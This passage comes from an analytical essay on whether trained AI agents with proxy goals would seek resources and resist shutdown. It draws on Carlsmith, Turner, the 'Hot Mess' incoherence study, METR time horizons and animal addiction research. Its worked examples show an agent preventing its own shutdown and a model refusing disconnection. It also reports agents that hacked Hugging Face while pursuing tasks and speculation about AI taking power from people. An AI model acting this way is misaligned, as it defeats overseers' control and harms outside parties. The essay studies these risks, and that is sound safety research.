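Short-sighted training may not produce short-term goals, which is a larger problem for the argument about proxy goals. The theorem about incentives describes an agent that maximizes the quantity it is trained on, but an agent with a proxy goal values something else. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Training would give it no incentive to do this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also think it is a good idea. They don't think this will necessarily happen, but consider it a reasonable concern.

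The approval could even encourage long-term goals. An overseer who approves of actions because they will help a company next year is rewarding the agent for acting as if it cared about next year. The agent might learn to care only about approval, but it might also come to value the company's future success, which accompanied the approval throughout training. The three experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measured whether agents exploited their rewards, not how far into the future the agents' goals extended.

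Rewarding outcomes over long periods seems more likely to produce the kind of agent that premise 2 describes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that long-term rewards increase the incentive for convergent subgoals, because an agent can earn more reward by gaining resources early and using them later. MONA removes this source of the incentive, which is useful even if it can't guarantee that the agent's own goals will be short-term.

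## What happens when the agent plans weakly or only sometimes?

An agent that plans weakly may never discover that money would get it more light, which conflicts with premise 5, that the agent notices how general means would help it. An agent that plans only sometimes may discover this but carry on out of habit, which conflicts with premise 1, that planning drives its behaviour. Either failure would undermine the argument, but neither reliably prevents the agent from seeking resources. Training can teach an agent that resources are good to have, so that it gathers them without working out why, and an agent that rarely plans may need to plan only once to start seeking them.

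### How far ahead the agent searches

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent searches when it compares plans. The blue-light agent can spend 10 days earning money for a second lamp, after which each day is worth 2 units instead of 1. Suppose it cares about all of the next 100 days but can only work out what will happen in the first few:

| Days searched | Look at the light from the start | Earn the money first | What the agent does |
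|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Ignores the money |
| 20 | 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 | Has no preference |
| 25 | 25 | 15 × 2 = 30 | Earns the money |
| 100 | 100 | 90 × 2 = 180 | Earns the money |

The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that cares only about the next 15 or 25 days, but the reason is different. An agent that cares only about the near future loses nothing it values by ignoring the money. The agent that searches 15 days ahead ends up with 100 units when it could have had 180, so it is making a mistake by its own standards and would change its mind if shown the full calculation.

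Searching further ahead can take far more computation. If the agent has three options each day and checks every sequence, there are about 14 million plans for 15 days and about 847 billion for 25. Practical planners avoid most of this work by dropping unpromising plans early or by planning in larger steps. An agent that treats "earn the money" as one step instead of ten can foresee getting the second lamp by searching only a step or two ahead.

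Shallow search, like a short horizon of concern, interferes less with avoiding shutdown than with earning money, because the agent can wait to act until the shutdown is two days away. An agent that searches 15 days ahead would never have earned the money, but at that point it compares the 2 units of light it would get if shut down with the 13 it would get by preventing the shutdown, and chooses to prevent it.

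### Estimates that replace search

Chess programs have long coped with limited depth by estimating how good the position is at the point where their search stops, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. A program that does this doesn't need to foresee checkmate to avoid losing its queen. The same method works for other planners:

value of a plan = value gained during the search + estimated value of the situation at the end

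Suppose the agent searches 15 days ahead and estimates that having a second lamp at the end is worth an extra V units. Earning the money is then worth 10 + V, compared with 15 for looking at the light, so the agent earns the money if V is more than 5. The lamp would actually add 1 unit on each of the remaining 85 days, or 85 units in total, so the agent will make the right choice even if its estimate is a tenth of that.

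An agent could learn such an estimate without doing the calculation. If it usually got more reward in training when it had two lamps, it could come to rate any situation with two lamps more highly. With accurate enough estimates, it would need to look only one day ahead. Starting work today leads to 180 units in total, while looking at the light today and starting work tomorrow leads to 1 + (89 × 2) = 179. The difference is so small that a slight error in the estimates could reverse the choice, though searching further ahead can make up for such errors.

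This weakens what premise 5 requires. The agent has to expect that the resource will help, but it doesn't have to understand how.

An agent can also keep using a learned estimate after it stops being accurate. With only 15 days left, an accurate planner doesn't work for the money, because doing so would yield 10 units instead of 15. But an agent that always adds 40 units for having a second lamp scores that plan at 50 and goes to work. The estimate now functions like a convergent drive, because it leads the agent to seek a resource that no longer serves its goal.

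Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorems about random goals, has argued that training could make AI systems seek power for its own sake, which he calls intrinsic power-seeking. People will train these systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power. When a system succeeds by gaining power, training reinforces whatever in its network led it to do so. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that this reinforcement will lead a system to seek power for itself and not just for the user. He expects such a system to seek power in unfamiliar situations even when doing so serves no larger plan.

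Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but notes that it differs from the usual argument that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Turner's argument depends instead on which motivations training creates, so it needs evidence about training. Carlsmith adds that an agent that valued power for its own sake would probably also seek it as a means, just as people who love money may make some to start businesses that make more.

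A drive can be hard to tell from a sensible shortcut. An agent that buys spare computing time without being able to say what it is for may want computing time for its own sake, or it may have learned that plans often go wrong and that a reserve is useful, much as people buy insurance. The difference should appear when someone shows the agent that the reserve can no longer help, because only an agent that was relying on a rough estimate of its usefulness then has a reason to correct the estimate and stop.

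### From having a plan to carrying it out

Carlsmith gives four conditions on an AI's agency for the usual argument about power-seeking to apply. It has to be able to search over plans and choose between them. In addition:

- Planning has to drive its behaviour in the case at hand.
- Its later behaviour has to be coherent enough for it to carry out the plan it chose.
- Its search has to include a plan that involves seeking power.

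An agent that can plan doesn't necessarily choose its actions by predicting their results and considering how much it would like them. A language model may write a decent business plan, for example, without choosing its words that way. People also do many things without planning them.

Carlsmith's example of poor execution is someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. How much such lapses matter depends on the plan. Suppose the blue-light agent has a 90% chance each day of sticking to its plan, and otherwise goes back to looking at the light. If one lapse ruins the whole job, it has about a 35% chance of completing 10 days of work. If it can pick up where it left off, it will finish in about 11 days on average. Preventing the shutdown takes only two days, so the agent has an 81% chance of doing that without a lapse. An unreliable agent is therefore more likely to complete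 schemes that are short or that it can resume after a lapse.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of planning on any given day and otherwise acts on habit. The chance that it plans ten days in a row, starting from any particular day, is one in 10 billion, but the chance that it plans at least once in 30 days is about 96%. If a single action on a day when it plans could stop its shutdown, its good habits on the other days would offer little protection.

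#### Options the agent never considers

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an agent might fail to consider seeking power. In the first, considering it would make no difference, because the agent would reject the idea. You may never have thought of embezzling money from your employer, for example, but you would dismiss the idea at once if you did. In the second, the agent overlooks something that would serve its goals. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, although by his own standards it would be very profitable. Carlsmith thinks the second kind of failure is more worrying to rely on, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent AI kept overlooking such options.

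Such mistakes may not last. If the blue-light agent has a 1% chance each day of thinking of the second lamp, it has about a 55% chance of doing so during the first 80 days, while it still has time to benefit. Another agent might also suggest the idea.

Carlsmith says that developers might be able to remove both kinds if they learn to edit or filter the plans an AI considers. Removing just one useful option could be difficult, though. To run ordinary errands, the agent has to know that money buys things, and it can use the same knowledge to get the second lamp. If developers remove that knowledge, the agent becomes less useful. If they remove only the plan to earn money for a lamp, they face a version of the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, because the agent might borrow a lamp or ask to be paid in lamps.

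Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already plan, act on their plans and carry them out, at least in weak forms. Developers are trying to make them better at this, since a good assistant or employee needs to be able to finish a week-long project. He finds it harder to judge whether these agents consider going rogue. He also expects people could get a lot of useful work from systems that don't meet the conditions, for instance because planning doesn't coherently drive what they do.

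### Trained habits and reasoning from consequences

Grace likewise doubts that an AI system has to be strongly goal-directed to be useful. She imagines a system that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as which way to move when it is in the hallway. It would make tidiness more likely, but it wouldn't look for new and strange ways to achieve it, and nothing would push it to become more goal-directed. She calls systems like this weak pseudo-agents. People have an economic reason to want AI that works out for itself how to reach an objective. But they also have a reason to avoid AI that pursues the objective in ways they didn't expect, so she thinks it is unclear which kind they will prefer.

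Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, makes a related objection in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks people who predict that AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says this argument assumes that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal and chooses its actions purely for their consequences. Anthropic's researchers, he says, have found that models are far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations that come from learning to predict human writing. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, but he doesn't think it follows from such a general argument.

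This objection's point about having one narrow goal doesn't affect the argument from odd proxies, because an agent with 200 wants can have as much use for resources as an agent with one. Its point about choosing actions for their consequences is more serious because it challenges premise 1.

In an online discussion of the essay, a defender of Amodei's position compares two programming agents. One looks for whatever would make the software most likely to get written, and may find that taking over the world would help. The other has what the defender calls "shaped cognition", meaning that training has taught it to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and find no mistake in it, but still not be motivated to act on it. In the defender's view, it would start to seek power only if training shaped it to care about power.

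The defender thinks that current language models mostly run on shaped cognition, and that developers may be able to keep it that way. But the evidence from people is mixed. People couldn't have reached the Moon without reasoning about consequences, yet experts in established fields often see the right thing to do, while novices make errors by trying to work it out. The two ways of thinking also rely on each other, since trained habits affect which plans people consider, and acting on habit often involves some planning about details.

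A critic in the same discussion replies that it doesn't matter which kind of thinking comes naturally to current models. The critic argues that an AI without any tendency to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough to do what people want from it. Even if someone built a very capable AI without that tendency, someone else could build a more powerful one that sought power, probably with much less effort. On this view, the best evidence comes from highly competitive, high-stakes settings, not from how most people live.

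The defender and the critic are partly talking about different systems. The defender describes what current training methods tend to produce, while the critic describes what would win a competition between very powerful agents. The defender's account seems more plausible for an agent that writes ordinary software, because the agent can do the job well without considering anything as distant as taking over the world. The critic may be right about harder tasks, but gives no evidence for the claim that a power-seeking AI would be easier to build.

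It also matters what a shaped agent applies its planning to. An agent that can plan how to fix a program might use the same ability to get more computing time for the work. Training could teach it to plan only about the program itself, but this restriction may be less reliable on tasks unlike those in training.

### Agents that settle for less than the best

Many of the theorems about random goals assume that the agent always chooses the best option. Turner and Tadepalli show that a much weaker condition, retargetability, is enough. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For an agent that compares outcomes, the settings could be the values it assigns to them.

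Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. The agent values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in some order, so there are six possible settings. The table gives its chance of avoiding the ghost, averaged over all six, for different ways of choosing:

| How the agent chooses | Average chance of avoiding the ghost |
|---|---|
| Picks the outcome it values most | 2/3 |
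| Picks the outcome it values least | 2/3 |
| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 5 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random from all three outcomes | 2/3 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0 |

The third agent is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. It rates the ghost as good enough under four of the six settings and picks it half the time in those settings, so it meets the ghost in a third of all cases. Satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to stay alive, because two of the three outcomes still require the player to survive.

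The general theorem uses the same pairing argument as the theorem for perfect planners, with settings in place of goals. If each setting that leads the agent to one set of outcomes has n partners of its own that lead it to another set, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set. For the agent that picks its favourite outcome in Pac-Man, n is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with that of either of two fruits.

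A decision rule that always picks the ghost isn't retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn". An agent with shaped cognition might also be stubborn, but in a safer way. If it does what training taught it regardless of its values, then changing those values won't make it seek power, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training itself, where the setting is the reward function and the outcome is what the trained agent does. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is hard for AI agents because it rarely rewards them. They argue that as training methods become more powerful, developers will be able to redirect them toward more outcomes by changing the reward. Most reward functions would then tend to produce agents that keep their options open. They also suggest, but only as speculation, that such agents would take power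 from people.

This result still requires the agent to be competent, though not to plan perfectly. Choosing an outcome at random differs from pressing buttons at random, which would probably get Pac-Man killed early. The blue-light agent that searches 15 days ahead without a learned estimate can't aim for an outcome that becomes worthwhile only after 20 days, however much its values change. Like the earlier results, the theorem counts settings without showing which ones training is likely to produce.

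### Do agents become more erratic on long tasks?

One way an agent could fail to carry out a plan is by behaving inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether language models that make mistakes tend to make the same mistake each time or different ones. They divided the error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

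error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose developers want a model to accept being disconnected, and they ask it about this 30 times. Scoring each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0 gives these results:

| Times the model accepts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
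| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety-relevant behaviour such as self-preservation. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer and on programming problems where they took more actions.

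Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts at the science questions and programming problems were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter attempts.

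Using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, the researchers also found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

The results for model size were less consistent. Among general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on the easy ones and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

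Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. An agent like that would often fail to meet Carlsmith's condition on carrying out plans.

#### What the measure leaves out

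Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. A rock would count as perfectly coherent by this measure, and, as the LessWrong user RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a model that makes very few errors can still score as highly incoherent.

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the formulas make error-incoherence on a single test equal to the success rate. The model in the table that accepts disconnection 27 times out of 30 therefore scores 0.9. It is much safer than a model that never accepts, but if it refuses 10% of the time, there is a 96% chance that it will refuse at least once in 30 separate attempts to disconnect it. Because error-incoherence depends on the success rate, comparisons between stronger and weaker models are harder to interpret. This dependence doesn't explain why errors became more incoherent with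 longer reasoning, since models generally did worse on those questions.

RobertM also thinks the evidence about size is weaker than the paper suggests. For the Gemma3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In the experiment with small networks, the smallest ones were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence about models that can do something but don't. Someone replying from the researchers' side agrees that calling the measure "coherence" confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

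The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but it may have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, and the result would reveal little about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

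The main limitation in applying these results to proxy goals is that the tasks have known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training objectives conflicted much with them. They also did this work in the summer of 2025, and more capable models have appeared since. They worry that where developers do train for the wrong objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as models become more capable. The key collector from the maze game is another relevant case, because its tendency to collect keys caused little trouble until the mazes changed. A test of this argument would need to look for consistent behaviour after such a change.

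#### Longer tasks and longer concerns

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, though a later correction reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear how much further the newest models have got.

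An agent that completes tasks of a given length half the time can still be unreliable on longer ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours, is equally likely to fail in each hour, and can't recover from a failure. If the blue-light agent's 10 days of work would take a person 80 hours, the model would have a 1 in 32 chance of completing it. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better.

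METR's time horizons measure capability, not how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes. A model may be able to complete a 16-hour programming task without caring what happens to the program afterwards, and a much weaker model could care about the next century but be unable to affect it.

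## Do animals and people with acquired wants plan for common means?

Animals and people can acquire strong wants for things that did not help their ancestors survive, such as a lit disc on a wall, cocaine or old stamps. Sometimes an acquired want only triggers a fixed response, even when that response makes the animal lose food. But acquired wants can also lead rats to solve new problems and people to earn money, which helps satisfy almost any want. This is decent evidence that agents with odd goals can come to seek common means, but it is a poor guide to how much they would seek them, because living things also have evolved drives for food and safety.

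### Pecking that cancels the food

Pigeons start to peck a small disc, or key, that lights up shortly before food arrives, although they would get the food without pecking. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes Brown and Jenkins's original experiment, in which 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once in 160 trials. Most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40.

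Williams and Williams (1969) then made each peck turn off the light and cancel the food for that trial, so a bird that left the key alone would get every meal. Most of their pigeons kept pecking and lost a good deal of food. Only one got more than 90% of the available food, according to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*. Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in rats and rabbits.

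The birds were somewhat sensitive to consequences. When Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up at the same time but had no effect on the food, the pigeons mostly pecked that one. They soon switched when the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys without warning. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key that cancelled the food with a white one that didn't, while making sure food came equally often with both. The pigeons responded to the difference, but they didn't stop pecking the red key altogether.

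Even so, the pigeons' pecking seems to have depended more on what the light predicted than on what the peck achieved. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one colour of light signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck would cancel whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked on food trials, losing the food, and didn't peck on shock trials, so they got the shock. A planner that wanted food and disliked shocks would have done the opposite, and one that simply enjoyed pecking would at least have pecked to avoid the shock.

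Persistent pecking doesn't appear in every laboratory. Sanabria and colleagues, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), found that cancelling the food nearly eliminated it, leaving an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Their procedure was a little different, but Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may also have differed. In their computer model, a planner and a store of learned cue values jointly decide what a pigeon does:

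score of an action = (1 − w) × planner's estimate + w × learned value of the cue

The planner's estimate is how much worse the action is than the best one available, so the best action gets 0. The number w is the weight on the cue. Holding back from the key earns no bonus for the cue's value. If food is worth 1 unit and the light has acquired a value of 0.5, the scores are:

| Weight on the cue (w) | Pecking | Holding back |
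|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 |

The model usually chooses the action with the higher score, so a bird with a weight of 0.9 tends to peck. Each peck that loses it food lowers the light's value a little, and each meal it gets by holding back raises the value again, so it never stops for good. Lesaint and colleagues used these two weights to reproduce both sets of results. Their simulated persistent birds lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in a session. But they chose the weights by hand to match the behaviour, so the model offers a possible explanation for the disagreement but doesn't establish that it is right.

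In this model, the planner correctly predicts that pecking makes the bird lose its food. The light's value affects the choice directly, without becoming a goal for the planner. An agent can therefore have an acquired want and be able to plan, yet not plan to satisfy that want. Premise 1 would then fail for that want, and the agent would have no reason to gather resources for it.

### Working for the cue itself

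Sign-tracking rats, which approach the lever that signals food, come closer to treating the cue as a goal. In *Dissociating the Predictive and Incentive Motivational Properties of Reward-Related Cues*, Robinson and Flagel (2008) tried to separate a cue's power to predict a reward from its power to motivate. Researchers usually test for motivation by letting the animal do something new, such as poking its nose into a hole, to make the cue appear without food. Robinson and Flagel found that the cue was a more effective reward for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers.

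This difference depends partly on the cue. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) used a tone instead of a lever. All the rats learned to go to the food cup, and the tone was equally effective as a reward for sign-trackers and goal-trackers. So an animal may work for a cue that it never approaches, and someone who watched only where it went would underestimate what it had come to want.

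Working for a cue shows that an acquired want can support behaviour that the original training never rewarded. But working for a cue doesn't require much planning. If a nose-poke happens to produce the lever, the lever's appearance can reinforce the nose-poke just as food would. The nose-poke is also useful only for getting that cue.

### A new puzzle every day

Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, gave rats a harder task. The rats wanted cocaine, an acquired want that has little to do with what a rat needs. It isn't quite a proxy goal, because cocaine acts directly on the brain's reward system instead of accompanying some other reward.

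In most experiments on drug-seeking, an animal gets the drug by repeating the same response, which tends to produce a habit. Singer and colleagues tested whether rats would still develop something like an addiction if they could never rely on habit. They first used food pellets to train the rats to operate a wheel, a lever and a nose port. Later the rats had to use these devices to solve a new puzzle each day to get five minutes with another lever that delivered cocaine.

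The cocaine phase began with 34 rats and included four weeks of puzzles, five days a week. The rats completed an average of 9.4 of the 10 trials allowed in each session.

The researchers tested how much the rats valued cocaine before and after this period. In one test, they lowered the dose per lever press every 10 minutes, from 383.5 micrograms down to 1.2, so that a rat had to press more and more to get the same amount. In another, each dose came with a foot shock that grew stronger every 10 minutes, rising from 0.10 to 0.79 milliamps.

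The rats did develop symptoms of addiction. They took more cocaine over time, became more motivated to get it and kept taking it despite the shocks. These symptoms were strongest in a subset of the rats. Seeking the drug still required dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in goal-directed behaviour, but not in the dorsolateral striatum, which many researchers associate with habits. The Society for Neuroscience's *Realistic Rodent Model of Drug Addiction* (2017), a news summary of the study, says this suggests the rats still relied on ingenuity.

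This is good evidence that an addiction-like want doesn't depend on a fixed habit of seeking the drug. It is weaker evidence that the rats planned, since a rat might solve a puzzle by trying the devices until something worked. The experiment also gave them no general resource to seek. A closer test of premise 3 would be to let rats earn tokens exchangeable for many different rewards, then check whether those that had acquired a want for cocaine began to collect more tokens.

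### Habit and choice in addiction

Singer and colleagues designed their puzzles to resemble what people with addictions have to do to get drugs. Before someone can take cocaine, they have to get money, find a seller and negotiate a purchase, often in difficult circumstances. The researchers accept that taking the drug may become automatic, but argue that getting it requires too much flexibility to be a habit.

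In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, the psychologist Lee Hogarth (2020) makes a broader case that addiction is mostly goal-directed, relying heavily on devaluation tests. The experimenter teaches an animal or person to do something for a reward, then makes the reward less valuable, for example by letting them have as much of it as they want. Next, the experimenter withholds the reward, so that they can't learn anything new from getting it, and measures how often they still respond. If they respond less, they must be acting on what they expect the reward to be worth now. If they respond as often as before, the response counts as a habit.

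One experiment that Hogarth reviews tested whether rats treat something as a means. The rats learned to press one lever to get access to a second lever, which gave them cocaine. The experimenters then stopped the second lever from giving cocaine. In a later test with only the first lever present, the rats immediately pressed it less, although they had never pressed it without getting anything. This is what we would expect if they had wanted the first lever only for what it led to.

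However, other animal experiments support the habit account. In four studies that Hogarth considers the most compelling, animals learned to work for both a drug and food. They worked less for the food after it was devalued, but devaluing the drug did not reduce their efforts to get it. Hogarth replies that such habits generally appear only when the animal has a single lever to press, and disappear when it can choose between levers for different rewards. He adds that they disappear as soon as pressing the lever delivers the devalued drug again. People usually have many options and get the drug when they seek it, so he doubts that such habits explain much human addiction.

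Among people, Hogarth counts 11 devaluation tests in seven papers, of which eight go against the habit account. In the other three, the drug users who seemed to act out of habit had also learned less about how the task worked. That matters because someone who doesn't know which button earns which reward can't reliably avoid the button whose reward has lost its value. Another nine tests measured whether people used knowledge of what their choices led to or just repeated choices that had been rewarded. Those results were more evenly split, with four reported as supporting the habit account.

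People with more severe addictions don't seem to ignore drawbacks either. In one study, 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often, but a larger food reward or a delay before the alcohol discouraged them from choosing it as much as it did the others. So they appeared to make the same kind of trade-off but value alcohol more.

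#### Replies to Hogarth

Supporters of the habit account point to animals that keep taking a drug despite punishment. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, 20% of rats kept responding for cocaine despite mild foot shocks after 100 days of taking it, but not after 40. Hogarth attributes this persistence to the animals valuing the drug more, and in 11 of the 15 studies he reviews, persistence was associated with other signs of high value. But *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* tested for habits directly, using devaluation, and linked resistance to punishment with habits that don't give way when they should.

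Heinz and colleagues, in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, object to Hogarth's framing. They point out that the brain areas behind habitual and goal-directed decisions overlap, which makes a strict division between the two doubtful. They also doubt that a shift toward habit explains compulsive drug use. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that Heinz and colleagues emphasise the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and neglect the similarities.

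The argument about proxy goals depends on whether people plan the steps that lead to what they want, so it can hold even if Hogarth is wrong on some points. For example, someone might plan carefully to get money for a drug and then take the drug out of habit. Hogarth's evidence about people seems more relevant to those earlier steps than experiments with a single lever. Its main weakness is that choosing between points for tobacco and points for chocolate is very different from planning weeks ahead.

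#### A want that comes and goes

Hogarth also thinks that bad moods and withdrawal can sharply but temporarily raise the value of a drug. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food, then smoked until they wanted no more. Smokers put in a good mood chose tobacco less afterwards, while those who reported feeling worse after the experimenters tried to lower their mood chose it more, even though they had just smoked.

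Suppose a smoker values a cigarette at 4 units and getting through the day without one at 6, so she doesn't smoke. If a bad afternoon raises the value of the cigarette to 8, she does. Both choices serve the goals she has at the time, but a want that surges for an hour mainly gives her a reason to get enough money for a packet, and much less reason to save.

Hogarth reports that people with more severe dependence are consistently willing to pay more for the drug. A strong acquired want can therefore make someone seek money urgently and still end up with less of it. Premise 3 concerns whether money is useful to such a person, and it plainly is, even if they don't accumulate it.

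### Why people want money

A smoker and a stamp collector want different things, but both can use money to get them. To want money, they only need to know what it buys, which most people learn from others long before they could work it out for themselves.

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask why money motivates people so strongly. One answer is that people treat it as a tool and want it for what it gets them. On this view money is an instrumental subgoal, which fits the argument about planners well.

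Lea and Webley don't think this is the whole explanation. Some drugs motivate people because they imitate the effects of natural incentives without providing the biological benefits. Lea and Webley suggest that money works partly in a similar way, so people are drawn to it more than its uses would justify. They conclude that money is both a tool and a drug, though they mean "drug" as a metaphor.

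The commentary *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) replies that the distinction is too loose to reveal much about money, since it is unclear how it applies even to sex, food and drugs. It adds that problem gamblers quite literally resemble drug addicts. Responding to this and other commentaries, Lea and Webley maintain that money is an exceptionally strong motivator and that its strength needs a biological explanation.

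If they are even partly right, the near-universal pursuit of money is weaker evidence for planning than it first appears. Money accompanies many different rewards, so people could become attached to it much as the maze agent became attached to keys. Two people with very different hobbies might both seek money because they had come to want money itself, not because each had worked out that it would help with their hobby.

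Making money useless would help show whether someone wants it only as a tool or has become attached to it. A traveller leaving a country for good with notes that no bank will exchange has good reason to spend them at the airport if she values them only as a tool. Keeping them would suggest some attachment, although she might just want a souvenir. Someone who keeps earning far more than he can spend is harder to interpret, because he may want security, status or something to leave to his children.

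### The drives that were already there

People and animals have evolved drives for food and safety, which give them reasons to seek resources and stay alive whatever else they come to want. Someone who earns money for stamps, for example, also has to eat. Human and animal behaviour therefore can't show what planning alone would produce in an agent without such drives.

The confound affects the animal experiments too. Before training began, Singer and colleagues limited their rats' food to keep them at about 90% of their normal weight, and the rats learned to use the puzzle devices for food before they worked for cocaine. When they later sought cocaine, an acquired want, they were using skills that hunger had helped them learn.

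Looking at changes in behaviour reduces the confound. Suppose someone who works 40 hours a week takes up sailing and starts working 45 to pay for a boat. She was already hungry and cautious, so these drives don't easily explain the extra five hours. Experiments can do something similar by changing the value of one reward. Hogarth describes rats that sought more heroin as soon as they went into withdrawal, even though they received none during the test. This doesn't fully remove the confound, since the sailor may be good at planning and earning only because she has had to support herself.

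Comparable evidence about survival is harder to find. People avoid death for so many reasons that an interest in sailing would make little measurable difference. Some acquired wants work against self-preservation. The rats in the puzzle experiment accepted shocks for cocaine, and people continue to use drugs they know are harming them. This doesn't refute the argument, because a planner that cared mostly about the next hour might do the same. But it does show that an agent can energetically pursue what it wants while taking worse care of itself.

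The scale of the behaviour is the most uncertain part. Suppose the sailor has 30 free hours a week and an hour of sailing is worth 1 unit to her. Each extra hour of work pays for improvements to the boat that add 0.05 units to the value of every hour she sails, but leaves her one hour less for sailing. If she works h extra hours, her total is (30 − h) × (1 + 0.05h):

| Extra hours of work | Value of her free time |
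|---|---|
| 0 | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| 5 | 25 × 1.25 = 31.25 |
| 10 | 20 × 1.5 = 30 |
| 15 | 15 × 1.75 = 26.25 |

She does best to work five extra hours and no more. She wants money purely as a means, and only a modest amount of it, because earning it takes time she would use to enjoy it. If she could pay other people to earn it for her at a profit, she would have reason to seek much more.

Real people also get tired, enjoy company and worry about prison, so the rarity of hobbyists who try to build a fortune is weak evidence of where a planner without those limits would stop. People who do pursue enormous fortunes aren't much better evidence, since they may want wealth or status for its own sake, and it is hard to tell how much they would have sought if they had only wanted to sail.

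## Do current AI agents seek such means, and why?

Some current AI agents seek outside access and resources, and some interfere with attempts to shut them down. In most of the closely studied cases, the agents were trying to finish or pass an assigned task. These cases are good evidence that capable agents can find generally useful means without anyone suggesting them, but much weaker evidence about agents with odd goals of their own. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much the agents worked out for themselves.

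### What a clean test would need

In a clean test, researchers would train many agents, each with a different odd goal, such as a liking for a certain light or sound. They would separately vary how far ahead the agents search and how far ahead they care about outcomes. They would then put each agent in an unfamiliar situation where it could give something up to gather a general resource or prevent its shutdown, and measure how often it did either. Training must never have rewarded either behavior, or habit could explain the result.

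The blue-light example shows what the argument predicts. The agent can spend 10 days earning money that doubles the value of each later day, or 2 days preventing a shutdown. If it always looks the same number of days ahead, four groups of agents should behave like this:

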